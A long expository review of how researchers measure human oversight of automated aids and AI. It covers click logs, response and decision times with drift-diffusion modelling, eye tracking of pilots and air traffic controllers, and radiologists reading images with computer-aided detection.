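A click log records every check only if people have to click to see the evidence. In the flight task that Skitka describes, the gauges and the map were always on the screen, so people could check them without clicking. In one experiment with this task, 80 students worked either with the aid or without it. Of six events that the aid was programmed not to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for those without it. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 3.9 times on average. They knew that the instruments were always accurate and that the aid was sometimes wrong. They even underestimated its accuracy, believing that about 82% of its directives were correct when 94% were.

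These students over-relied on the aid by any reasonable definition, but not because they overrated it. Since they didn't have to open anything to see the gauges, we can't tell from their button presses whether they never looked at them or looked and followed the aid anyway.

Hiding the evidence solves this problem but changes the task. Each check requires a click, which may discourage people from checking. People also lose the help of peripheral vision. In the dial experiments, pointers near their limits drew people's eyes, but an abnormal reading can't do that while it is hidden. On the other hand, having to choose what to open may make people think harder about what they need. The share of evidence that people open in AutoCAMS may therefore be higher or lower than the share they would look at in a control room with everything on display.

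Many supervisors make some checks that leave a record and others that may not. A programmer who runs a test leaves a trace in a log, but one who finds a mistake by reading the code may leave none. A radiologist may have the whole image in view from the start and not need to open anything to check it. In such jobs, a low count of opened items can mean that the person did not check or that they checked by eye.

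## How long people take to respond

People can check an AI's output by eye without clicking anything, but checking still takes time. A computer can easily record response times, so they might reveal careless checking that a click log would miss. Researchers measure several different times, which are easy to confuse.

Acceptance time runs from when an output appears until the person accepts it. Processing time is how long the person spends on one piece of evidence. Detection time runs from when a failure starts until the person responds to it.

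Suppose two operators each open four readings and accept a diagnosis after 24 seconds. The first spends five seconds studying each reading and four more ordering the repair. The second glances at each reading for two seconds and spends the remaining 16 on a different task. Their acceptance times are the same, but the first operator's processing time is two and a half times as long.

People who never notice a failure have no detection time, so the average excludes them. If half of a group notice after four seconds and the rest never do, the group's average is four seconds. A group in which everyone notices after six seconds has a slower average, even though nobody missed the failure. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting what share of people had noticed by each point in time.

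### Slowing down at a contradiction

Manzey and colleagues recorded acceptance time and processing time in the AutoCAMS experiment, in which 43% of students accepted the aid's first wrong diagnosis, most of them after a complete check. Students who rejected the diagnosis spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas those who accepted it kept to their usual pace.

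The researchers inferred from the unchanged pace that these students had not noticed the contradiction, since noticing and overruling it should have taken extra time. That is plausible but indirect, because a student could dismiss an odd reading in a moment. In the follow-up that stopped the simulation to question students, four of the five who went wrong after a complete check could not report the readings correctly. This evidence is more direct, though the group is very small. The two experiments support each other, and the best explanation for most of these errors is that students looked at the readings without taking them in.

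Processing time did not predict who would miss the aid's error. Over the three blocks in which the aid was right, students who later missed the error spent as long per reading as those who later caught it. The slowing therefore shows that someone has noticed a problem, not that they habitually read with care. An employer could treat a steady pace as a warning sign only if they already knew that the evidence contradicted the output, and then they could simply check whether the person had accepted the output.

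Acceptance time was also a poor guide to over-reliance. Students whose aid carried out the whole repair once they confirmed it took an average of 20.9 seconds to respond to an alarm with the correct repair, while students with either of the other two aids took more than 28 seconds. Yet 36% of the faster group accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 43% and 50% of the other groups. With 14 people per group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The faster group skipped some time-consuming tests, but confirming a repair may also be quicker than choosing one from a menu.

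In the follow-up, an early wrong diagnosis lowered students' questionnaire ratings of trust and increased the share of readings they opened, but had no significant effect on acceptance time. Only five of the 44 students in this comparison accepted the final wrong diagnosis, which is too few to conclude that trust ratings predict errors better than acceptance time does.

### Why a quick acceptance is ambiguous

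Psychologists often model a choice between two options as a gradual accumulation of evidence. The accumulated evidence is like a marker on a line between "accept" and "reject". The marker moves as the person takes in information, with some random jitter because the evidence is noisy, and the person decides when it reaches either end.

Four quantities determine what happens:

- The drift, v, is the average speed at which evidence moves the marker. It is positive (towards "accept") for a correct output and negative for a wrong one.
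- The noise, σ, is the size of the jitter.
- The boundaries lie at +b for "accept" and −b for "reject". A cautious person has boundaries far apart.
- The starting point, s, is zero for an impartial person and positive for someone who leans towards the AI's answer before looking at the evidence.

Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016) give formulas for this model in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*. In the notation used here, the probability of accepting an output is

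P = (1 − e^(−2v(b + s)/σ²)) / (1 − e^(−4vb/σ²))

and the mean decision time is

T = (b(2P − 1) − s) / v.

The marker starts at s and finishes at b(2P − 1) on average, so the average decision time is the distance b(2P − 1) − s divided by the marker's speed. This excludes the time needed to perceive the output and press a key, which researchers estimate separately.

Suppose a reviewer has boundaries at ±1 and starts 0.5 towards the AI's answer, with the noise set to 1. For a wrong output with a drift of −1, P = (1 − e³)/(1 − e⁴) = 0.356, so the reviewer rejects about 64% of wrong outputs. The mean time is (−0.288 − 0.5)/(−1) = 0.79, in arbitrary units. The table compares this biased reviewer with two impartial ones. The hasty reviewer learns from the evidence at the same rate but decides on much less of it, with boundaries at ±0.3. The skilled reviewer has boundaries at ±0.38 but extracts information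 four times as fast.

| Reviewer | Rejects wrong outputs | Accepts correct outputs | Mean time, wrong outputs | Mean time, correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 64.4% | 96.8% | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Hasty | 64.6% | 64.6% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Skilled | 95.4% | 95.4% | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The biased and hasty reviewers both miss about 36% of seeded errors, so an employer cannot tell them apart by their misses alone. They differ on correct outputs, where the hasty reviewer rejects more than a third. Decision time alone does not separate the hasty reviewer from the skilled one, because both are fast. An employer who investigated everyone with short decision times would waste effort on the skilled reviewer and overlook the biased one, who is the slowest of the three.

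Reducing over-reliance does not always require slowing people down. If the biased reviewer stopped favouring the AI and changed nothing else, the share of wrong outputs they missed would fall from 36% to 12%, while their mean time on those outputs would drop slightly, from 0.79 to 0.76. They would take longer over correct outputs and accept 88% of them instead of 97%.

The model may also explain why decisions that catch errors tend to be slow. The biased reviewer takes 0.42 on average to accept an output, whether it is right or wrong, and 0.99 to reject one. Wrong outputs take longer only because more of them are rejected. This resembles the AutoCAMS result, where students who accepted the wrong diagnosis kept to their normal pace. However, the model describes a whole decision, not the time spent on each reading.

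*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) proposes fitting a model of this kind to people who work with AI. It treats very short decision times as a symptom of a starting point too close to the AI's answer, but the hasty and skilled reviewers show that short times alone are not enough to establish this. Fitting the model to choices and times together is more informative, but it can still mislead. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of 28 publications that apply such models to people in traffic, warns that the drift, boundaries and starting point can compensate for one another in the fitting. So a better fit with an adjustable starting point does not by itself show that people were biased.

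### Two attempts to fit such models

van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) fitted a related model in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*. In two experiments with 46 people each, participants saw X-rays with advice on whether a bone was broken and had to agree or disagree quickly. The researchers attributed the advice to an AI in one half of the session and to humans in the other. Participants accepted wrong advice 26% of the time in the first experiment and 22% in the second. They took 90 milliseconds longer over "AI" advice in the first and 47 milliseconds longer in the second, but the label had little effect on how often they agreed.

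In this model, evidence for agreeing and evidence for disagreeing build up separately, and whichever reaches its threshold first determines the answer. The researchers attribute the delay to extra caution about AI. They also report a prior preference for agreeing with advice, which was 5 to 30 times as large as the effect of the AI label. But their estimates for AI advice in the second experiment don't look like a prior preference.

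| | Distance to "agree" | Distance to "disagree" |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 4.37 | 3.01 |
| Advice was wrong | 3.03 | 4.43 |

In both rows, the starting point is closer to the wrong answer. A person who has not yet examined the X-ray cannot know whether the advice is right, so a real head start would favour agreeing in both rows or disagreeing in both. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* notes more generally that it is circular to let thresholds depend on what the person is still trying to find out. In the first experiment, the estimates for AI advice clearly favoured agreement only when the advice was wrong. The case for a built-in lean towards agreeing is therefore weaker than the size of the reported effect suggests.

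Advice can also affect how people process the evidence. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues had 24 people judge whether pairs of aircraft would come too close to each other. Each person made 2,400 decisions, half of them with an aid that was right 90% of the time. They were correct 94% of the time when the aid was right, compared with 89% in similar cases without the aid, but only 73% of the time when the aid was wrong. Wrong advice also slowed their correct answers.

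According to the fitted model, advice worked mainly by slowing the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer. Its pull towards the advised answer was too weak to trigger a response without evidence from the display. If that is right, bad advice affects people partly by making them slower to reject it, which a search for quick acceptances would miss. However, participants had unusual reasons to be careful. The bonus scheme penalised accepting wrong advice nine times as heavily as rejecting correct advice, and participants knew the penalty was substantially larger.

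### Decision times with AI advice

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to decide whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others had one of four kinds of AI support, which was right 70% of the time. People who received only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds per decision on average. People who could explore the evidence with the AI's help but received no recommendation took 48.5 seconds. Accuracy did not differ significantly.

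The kinds of error people made did change. People who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than people working alone. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from those working alone. An accuracy score would not show this shift, because people who say "yes" more readily find more real themes but also accept more false ones. However, the shift is in how readily people said "yes", not how often they agreed with the AI, so it does not establish that recommendations made people accept more wrong advice. The time difference is also hard to interpret, since using tools to explore evidence takes time even when it doesn't help.

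Other results suggest that decision time mostly reflects whether people agree with the AI. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), participants made a diagnosis, heard an AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. They took 2.7 seconds on average when the AI confirmed their diagnosis and 6.0 seconds when it contradicted them. The odds of changing their answer were about 230 times higher after a contradiction. A quick final answer here usually meant that the AI had confirmed the participant's diagnosis, which is dangerous if both were wrong.

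Taking longer to respond can even accompany more reliance on AI. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants stated a belief, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their answer with a slider. Those who took longer after seeing the recommendation were more likely to revise their belief, and revised it further. The time they had spent on their original belief predicted neither the likelihood nor the size of the revision. The paper warns against reading the link between response time and revision as causal, because deciding how far to move the slider itself takes time.

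None of these studies tests whether people who generally decide quickly accept more wrong advice than people who decide slowly. Such a test would need to compare people's usual decision times on correct outputs with how many seeded errors they later miss. The AutoCAMS experiment made this comparison for time per reading and found no difference.

### What else changes the time

People take longer to judge difficult outputs and are also more likely to get them wrong. In a batch of varying difficulty, the slowest acceptances may therefore include many of the missed errors, even if spending longer on any given output would help. Comparing people's times is fair only if they review the same outputs or equally difficult ones.

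Response times also depend on how reliable the AI is. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people decided faster with a more reliable aid and accepted more of its correct advice, but rejected wrong advice just as often. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people took longer to reach correct answers with an unreliable aid than with no aid. Better software could therefore shorten decision times without making people less careful.

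*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* shows that a standard based on unaided work can be misleading when people have an automated aid. Participants had to work out which ship was hostile, and those who took more steps, and therefore more time, tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.47). But an automated aid reduced the average number of steps from 20.0 to 15.9 while accuracy went up. A minimum number of steps based on unaided performance would have wrongly suggested that the aid was making people careless.

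When people respond to written outputs, much of their time goes into reading. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations appeared word by word and timing began once the text was complete, so the recorded time could include reading for slow readers but not for fast ones. People took much longer when the explanation was extremely persuasive, and their times varied widely. Response time alone cannot show whether they were rereading the explanation, doubting it or coming to accept it. Similar problems arise when timing programmers and radiologists, because code varies in length and scans vary in complexity.

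Interruptions lengthen response times without adding any checking. Together, the two side tasks in AutoCAMS came up about three times a minute, so a decision that took 28 seconds would usually overlap with at least one. In an office, if a reviewer leaves a document open over lunch, the long response time will look like careful checking. Using a person's median time instead of their average reduces the effect of a few long breaks, but not of constant small distractions.

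Finding an error adds time too, since the reviewer may reread the evidence, work out what is wrong and write an explanation. People who caught an error will therefore probably take longer than people who missed it, even if both groups were equally careful until the error was spotted. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports that explanations led users to think for longer when they disagreed with an AI model. The explanations might have encouraged scrutiny, or people who already disagreed might have had more to think about.

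Response time is most informative when it is too short for a full check. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to read a 600-word report, so if they approve it after ten seconds, they cannot have read it all. They may still have checked the one figure that mattered. A longer response time doesn't show that they checked the report, because someone who takes three minutes may have been paying attention to something else.

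## Eye tracking in cockpits and control rooms

An eye tracker can show where someone was looking during the period being timed. This is most useful where the evidence is always on display, as in a cockpit or air traffic control room.

### From a camera image to a fixation

Most eye trackers film the eye under infrared light. *RELAY* (2025) explains that in the usual arrangement the pupil looks dark and the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye, shows a bright reflection of the light. Software finds the centres of the pupil and the reflection. When the eye turns, the pupil moves relative to the reflection, so the offset between them indicates the direction of gaze. The system needs calibration to turn that offset into a position on a display. *Eye tracker calibration* (2024) describes the most common procedure. The person looks at a few markers in known positions, and the software fits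 equations that convert positions in the camera image into positions on the screen.

An eye tracker produces a stream of gaze points, often 50 or 60 a second. Software sorts these into fixations, when the eye rests, and saccades, when it jumps from place to place. Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, counted a gaze point as part of a fixation if the eye was moving at less than 100 degrees per second. At 60 readings a second, the eye could shift by up to 1.7 degrees between readings and still count as resting. Researchers then draw areas of interest around the displays and add up the time spent looking at each.

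*Enhancing precision in human neuroscience* distinguishes three measures of data quality. Accuracy is how close the recorded gaze position is to where the person is looking. Precision is how little the recorded position jitters during a fixation. Tracking loss is the share of time without a usable reading. *Gaze Error Estimation and Linear Transformation to Improve Accuracy* (2025) notes that accuracy often gets worse during a session because changes in lighting or pupil size after calibration can shift the recorded position.

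A one-degree error in measured gaze direction is about 1.2 centimetres on a display 70 centimetres away. That rarely matters if the area of interest is a whole screen. If it is a line of small text at the top of the screen, the eye tracker can record every glance at the text as a glance at the instrument below it. Collecting more data will not help, because the error is always in the same direction.

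Zaal and colleagues did not calibrate their tracker for each pilot, so they could tell which display a pilot was looking at but not which part of it. They also had to discard the recordings of two of their 19 pilots, one of whom wore glasses. Head-up displays project flight data onto a transparent screen in front of the window. Sarter (2024) points out in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a report for the US aviation regulator, that eye tracking cannot show whether a pilot is reading these data or looking through them at the runway.

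### The main metrics

The most common metric is an area's share of dwell time, which researchers calculate in two ways. Sarter divides the time spent looking at one area by the total time spent looking at all areas of interest. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, divide it by the length of the task. Suppose that during a 100-second approach, a pilot looks at the altimeter for 10 seconds and at other areas of interest for 70, and the tracker loses the pilot's eyes for the remaining 20. The altimeter's share is 12.5% by the first method and 10% by the second.

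Dwell shares also don't show timing. Someone who looks at a gauge for one second in every ten has the same dwell share as someone who looks for six seconds straight once a minute. If a fault is visible for ten seconds, the first person will always have a chance to see it, but the second will have a chance only about a quarter of the time. The difference shows up in neglect latency, the time between looking away from an area and looking at it again, which is 9 seconds for the first person and 54 for the second.

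Event-triggered fixations are looks at an area within a set time after something happens there, such as a warning or a change of autopilot mode. Of the eye-tracking measures, they are the closest equivalent to the checks in a click log, because they show whether the operator looked at a particular piece of evidence when it mattered.

Gaze entropy measures how unpredictable the eyes are. It comes in two forms, which *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation* (2024) recommends using together. Stationary entropy describes how evenly someone spreads their gaze over the areas:

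H_s = −Σᵢ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of looking that area i receives. Transition entropy describes how hard it is to predict the next area from the current one:

H_t = −Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

Here p(j|i) is the probability that the next fixation falls on area j when the current one is on area i. Both are measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and zero means the next fixation is certain.

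Suppose a controller watches a radar screen and an automated aid, and each display receives half of the fixations. The table shows four such controllers, who differ only in how likely they are to switch displays after each fixation.

| Chance of switching | Stationary entropy | Transition entropy | Average number of fixations before returning to a display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
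| 90% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 |
| 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 10 |

A controller who switches between two displays 90% of the time and one who switches 10% of the time have the same dwell shares, stationary entropy and transition entropy. But the one who switches less often leaves each display unwatched for nine times as long at a stretch. Low transition entropy can therefore mean either a disciplined scan or a gaze that stays too long on one display.

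The calculation also depends on what counts as a transition. *Action capability constrains visuo‐motor complexity during planning and performance in on‐sight climbing* excludes successive fixations on the same area. With only two displays, that rule would give everyone an entropy of zero, since a person who leaves one display can only go to the other. Using many small areas makes the estimate unstable in a short recording, as *Eye Gaze Entropy Reflects Individual Experience in the Context of Driving* (2025) warns, because many of the possible moves never occur. Eight areas, for example, allow 56 different moves.

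Entropy has not reliably indicated good or bad monitoring. Sarter describes one experiment in which pilots' scanning became more random while they searched for a malfunction they knew was there, and another in which more random scanning was associated with feeling threatened by an engine failure and flying worse. *Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance* (2018) found no significant difference in entropy between the best and worst performers among pilots looking for faults on an instrument panel.

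### People who did not look

The clearest link between looking less and missing errors comes from air traffic control. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid that warned of conflicts (aircraft on course to come too close to each other). When the aid failed, controllers were worse at detecting the conflict than when they had no aid. Only the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less with the aid than without it.

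Unlike the 1993 flight simulation, this study measured how much people looked separately from what they missed. The result fits the idea that the aid harmed detection by drawing people's eyes away from the raw evidence. But the controllers chose how much to look, so those who looked less may also have thought less hard about what they saw.

Sarter describes a smaller cockpit experiment with a similar result. Van Dijk and colleagues (2011) had six two-pilot crews fly a simulator in which the captain's and first officer's airspeed readings slowly drifted apart. Pilots who spent more time looking at the other pilot's display discovered the discrepancy sooner. Some of them may have looked because they already suspected a problem, in which case their suspicion partly caused the extra looking.

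Pilots often fail to look at what the automation is doing. Modern airliners display the current modes of the autopilot and automatic throttle in the flight mode annunciations, a row of short labels at the top of the main flight display. Björklund and colleagues (2006) recorded 418 mode changes in simulated flights from Amsterdam to London. Pilots never looked at about 40% of the changes. The pilot flying, who controls the aircraft, looked at the label after 56% of changes, and the pilot monitoring, who is supposed to check both the aircraft and the other pilot, after 65%.

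How much this matters depends on whether the two pilots missed the same changes. Both missed about 15% of changes if each looked independently of the other, and 35% if the pilot flying also missed every change that the pilot monitoring missed.

A pilot who looks at the mode labels after a mode change may be doing so by chance rather than in response to the change. Dill and Young (2015), in *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck*, recorded ten airline crews during more than 230 simulated approaches. The pilot flying looked at the labels every 9.5 seconds on average, and the pilot monitoring every 4.1 seconds. If looks came at random with those average gaps, the pilot flying would look at the labels within ten seconds after about 65% of mode changes, and the pilot monitoring after about 91%.

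Dill and Young found that pilots looked at the mode labels slightly less often within five seconds of a mode change than at other times. To show that pilots notice these changes, researchers would need to find more looks just after them. The comparison probably understates any response because it included the five seconds before each change, when pilots had nothing to respond to yet. Still, it gives no sign that the labels caught their attention.

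### People who looked and did nothing

In 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published an experiment in which 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a simulator for an hour. During the cruise, the pilots entered a new altitude, which put the automation into a mode that would keep the plane level when it was due to descend. A label correctly showed this mode, but no alarm sounded. Mumaw and Billman report that only four pilots made sure the right mode was on before the descent point. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the label while it showed the wrong mode and done nothing.

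An examiner using only the gaze data would have detected seven of the 16 failures. Many of the pilots whose plane did not descend were surprised and could not explain why.

On three occasions, the researchers also displayed a mode label that made no sense at that point in the flight. Between 10 and 12 pilots looked at the label each time, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that it was inappropriate. The false labels did not change how the plane flew, so pilots had less reason to react to them than to the wrong descent mode. Pilots may also have thought a label odd without saying so.

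Some of the pilots may have read the mode label without understanding it. A pilot who reads "VNAV ALT" but does not know that this mode prevents the descent has a gap in knowledge, and looking harder would not help. The researchers questioned the pilots about the modes and found such gaps. Attention also played a part, as glances at the mode labels lasted 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same display.

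Short glances may be enough to read a short label, but a study of five pilots by Diez and colleagues (2001) suggests that they can also be a sign of shallow reading. The researchers interrupted simulated flights and asked pilots what the instruments had shown. Pilots remembered altitude and airspeed well but mode labels badly, and they tended to look 200 to 300 milliseconds longer at the items they recalled. This resembles the AutoCAMS result, where students who noticed that the diagnosis was wrong looked longer at the readings.

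The experiment that moved the gauges to the centre of the screen still allowed people to look elsewhere. Duley and colleagues (1997) superimposed the automated gauges on the tracking task, so that anyone following the target had the gauges in their line of sight. Detection of automation failures still suffered. Looking away therefore cannot fully explain complacency in these simulations.

Airline crews can overlook other aircraft as well as mode labels. In 28 of the approaches that Dill and Young studied, another aircraft converged on the crew's path and came too close. The navigation display, a map that includes nearby traffic, showed the aircraft. In 13 cases neither pilot mentioned it in time, and in six of those they never mentioned it. During the conflicts, at least one pilot was looking at the map about 27% of the time, similar to the rest of the flight, and looks lasted 3.5 to 4 seconds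 on average.

Dill and Young interpret these cases as inattentional blindness, a failure to notice something unexpected in plain view while attending to something else. That is plausible, but their area of interest was the whole map, so pilots may have been looking at a different part of it. Some may also have seen the intruder and taken it for a quirk of the simulation. Detection depended heavily on the scenario. Crews noticed the other aircraft in nine of ten flights when it converged early, but in one of seven when it turned across their path late in the approach.

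No alert sounded in any of these conflicts, and Dill and Young think crews have come to expect one whenever something is wrong. If so, these were omission errors in the strict sense, because the crews had the evidence in front of them but were waiting for an alert.

### How automation moves the gaze

People may look away from an instrument because they have grown complacent or because the automation has changed their job. In *Effects of the Automation Level on Gaze Behavior*, Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues had 20 Airbus A320 pilots steer approaches by hand with different levels of automation. Some approaches had a flight director, which shows pilots how to steer on the attitude indicator, and some also had automatic thrust, which controls the speed.

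With the flight director on, the pilot flying looked more at the attitude indicator and less at the instruments that show how far the plane has strayed from its path. With automatic thrust on, they looked less at speed and engine readings. With these aids, they flew better and had a lower workload. Without either aid, five of the 20 pilots had to break off the approach.

Much of this shift may be sensible. The flight director calculates the steering from the plane's position, so a pilot who follows it accurately has less need to check the position separately. But a faulty flight director can look normal, and only the neglected instruments would reveal the fault. Mercier and colleagues did not introduce any failures, so their results cannot show whether the pilots would have noticed one.

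The gaze of the pilot monitoring did not change significantly with the level of automation. This is reassuring because a second pilot who keeps watching the raw readings can compensate for one who does not. However, Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, found that when the pilot flying shifted attention from the main flight display to the navigation display, the pilot monitoring did the same, and a second pilot who neglects the same instrument as the first adds little protection.

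Experts can also be wrong about where automation draws the eyes. Instructors at a US airline expected the flight director to hold the attention of the pilot monitoring on the main flight display. When Zaal and colleagues tested this, pilots spent 41% of the final approach looking at that display with the flight director on and 49% with it off, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

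The same experiment included seeded errors, although a person introduced most of them. The captain was secretly working with the researchers and made scripted mistakes, such as asking for more wing flap while the plane was still too fast. Pilots who dealt with the problems appeared to look more at whichever display held the relevant information, while those who failed divided their gaze in much the same way whatever the problem was. Few pilots failed, and the researchers treated the comparison as exploratory, so the finding is promising but tentative.

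The study also shows that neglect latency can be misleading when the measurement period ends with the person's response, because people who respond too fast look more attentive than they were. Some pilots made the error of setting the flaps as soon as the captain asked, which ended the period over which the researchers measured their gaze. They had so little time to look away that their neglect latencies were close to zero, and they seemed to be the most attentive of all the pilots.

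### No agreed way to scan

Judging a pilot's gaze requires some idea of where the pilot should look, and aviation has no agreed standard. The US regulator's instrument flying handbook, which Sarter quotes, describes several scan patterns but recommends no specific one. In the radial pattern, the pilot spends 80 to 90% of the time looking at the attitude indicator and glances quickly at the instruments around it. In the rectangular pattern, the pilot looks around the instruments and gives each equal weight.

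Professionals also differ in how they scan their instruments. Haslbeck and Zhang (2017) recorded the eye movements of 51 airline pilots during a manual approach and identified four main patterns. Among short-haul pilots, those who used the radial pattern strayed further sideways from the approach path than those whose eyes moved in triangles. The researchers did not assign the patterns, so the patterns may not have caused this difference. Flying accurately by hand is also a different skill from catching a fault in the automation.

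Sarter concludes that existing guidance mostly describes the desired outcome and gives little detail on how to achieve it. Researchers have plenty of data on where pilots look but have not yet established which gaze patterns lead to better performance. Until they do, gaze data cannot show that a pilot is complacent, except when the pilot misses a look that is plainly necessary, such as checking the mode label before the descent.

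Airlines have been cautious about using eye trackers for similar reasons. Sarter reports that Qantas was the first to build one into a full flight simulator, but in early 2024 she knew of no US airline that used them in pilot training. One airline outside the US used its tracker mainly for research, such as finding out why pilots continue approaches they should abandon. It cited the price, the difficulty of fitting the equipment into simulators, and the amount of data instructors would have to interpret. Another planned a large trial in a Boeing 777 simulator and hoped to derive rules such as looking at the airspeed four to seven times during the final approach.

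Such a rule would at least be a stated standard. But if successful pilots adapt their gaze to the problem, as the results of Zaal and colleagues suggest, requiring a fixed number of looks could penalise a pilot who was investigating a fault. Feedback on gaze may still be useful in training. In a small trial by Lefrançois and colleagues (2021), seven airline pilots saw recordings of their own eye movements and those of highly accurate pilots. Their monitoring and manual flying improved compared with seven pilots who did not see any recordings.

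### What gaze needs beside it

Mumaw and Billman support the use of eye trackers but argue against relying on them alone. To notice and deal with a problem, a person has to look at the evidence, register it, understand what it implies and act, and a tracker records only the first of these steps.

Pilots can look at an instrument without taking in what it shows. Their minds wander while their eyes stay on the instruments, and a complicated radio message can take up their attention while they stare at a display. Expectation also affects what people see. Mumaw and Billman cite the crash of Spanair flight 5022, in which a visual check did not reveal that the flaps were in the wrong position for take-off. In other accidents, disoriented pilots have kept pushing the nose down while an automatic voice warned of terrain.

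To find where the chain breaks, Mumaw and Billman recommend combining gaze with other kinds of evidence. Control actions come closest to a gold standard, because a pilot who takes the right action at the right time has probably completed the whole chain. What pilots say to each other or to air traffic control can reveal what they have noticed. Researchers can also hide a display for a moment and ask the pilot what it showed, or test whether the pilot knows what a mode does.

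The table applies this approach to a pilot who leaves the wrong descent mode on.

| Looked at the label | Can name the mode | Knows what the mode does | Most likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes or no | Did not check |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Looked without seeing |
| Yes | Yes | No | Did not understand the mode |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Forgot to act, or left it too late |

Each problem needs a different remedy. Reminders to look would help only the pilot in the top row, and training on the modes would mainly help the pilot who could name the mode but didn't know what it did.

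The extra measures also have weaknesses. A pilot can take the right action out of habit without understanding why. Questions during the flight may prompt pilots to watch things they would otherwise ignore, and questions afterwards depend on memory. Mumaw and Billman therefore prefer measures that fit into normal work, such as callouts crews already make.

Failing to look at a necessary piece of information is strong evidence of a lapse, but looking at it is only weak evidence of oversight. If all four pilots who set the right descent mode had looked at the label, then nine of the 13 pilots who looked still let the error through, and none of the seven who did not look corrected it.

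The main exception is peripheral vision. People can pick up movement without looking straight at it, as the dial experiments showed, and pilots can notice from the corner of the eye that the airspeed is changing fast or that the other pilot is reaching for a control. Pilots can also get information through other senses. One pilot in Sarter's focus groups kept a hand on the throttles, which move by themselves on Boeing aircraft, and noticed departures from the descent path almost before the instruments showed them. A mode label, however, is a few small letters that a person has to look at to read. If the recording is good enough to rule out a glance that the eye tracker missed or put in the wrong place, and nobody has read the label aloud, a pilot who never looked at it almost certainly did not check it.

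## Eye tracking when radiologists read images with computer support

Radiologists have to search for a tumour because it can be anywhere in an image, whereas pilots know where to find the mode label. Software that marks suspicious spots can affect both where radiologists look and what they conclude. The software can leave a cancer unmarked or mark something harmless.

Alberdi and colleagues (2004) had readers examine mammograms (breast X-rays) with and without computer-aided detection (CAD), an early type of software that marks suspected cancers. Readers found 46% of the cancers that the software left unmarked when they worked without it, but only 21% when they used it. They missed 54% of these cancers even without CAD, so the difficulty of the images explains all but about a third of the misses with CAD (25 out of every 79).

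Wrong suggestions can do as much harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

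| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, but does not compare either with reading without AI. Right suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column, so the harm from wrong suggestions, relative to working alone, could be smaller than the drop implies. The simulated AI was also wrong far more often than systems in clinical use. The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists can follow bad advice, but it did not measure how often they do so at work.

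Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries. On scans where the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers gave an all-clear rating 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it, while the rate for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports a 7% automation bias rate among 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in images. This rate counts only cases where an expert first answered correctly alone and then switched to the AI's wrong answer.

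These results establish that readers went wrong, but not whether they failed to look at the evidence or looked and misjudged it.

### Three ways to miss a lesion

Eye tracking can help separate these possibilities. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes how Kundel and Nodine classified the lung nodules that radiologists missed on chest X-rays.

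| Kind of miss | What the eyes did | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Never fixated the nodule | About 30% |
| Recognition | Fixated within 2.8 degrees of it for less than 600 milliseconds | About 25% |
| Decision | Fixated within 2.8 degrees of it for longer than that | About 45% |

In a recognition miss, the radiologist looks at the nodule but doesn't notice it. In a decision miss, the radiologist presumably notices the nodule but judges it harmless. The radiologists had looked at or near about 70% of the nodules they missed, so checking only whether they looked would not have caught most of these errors.

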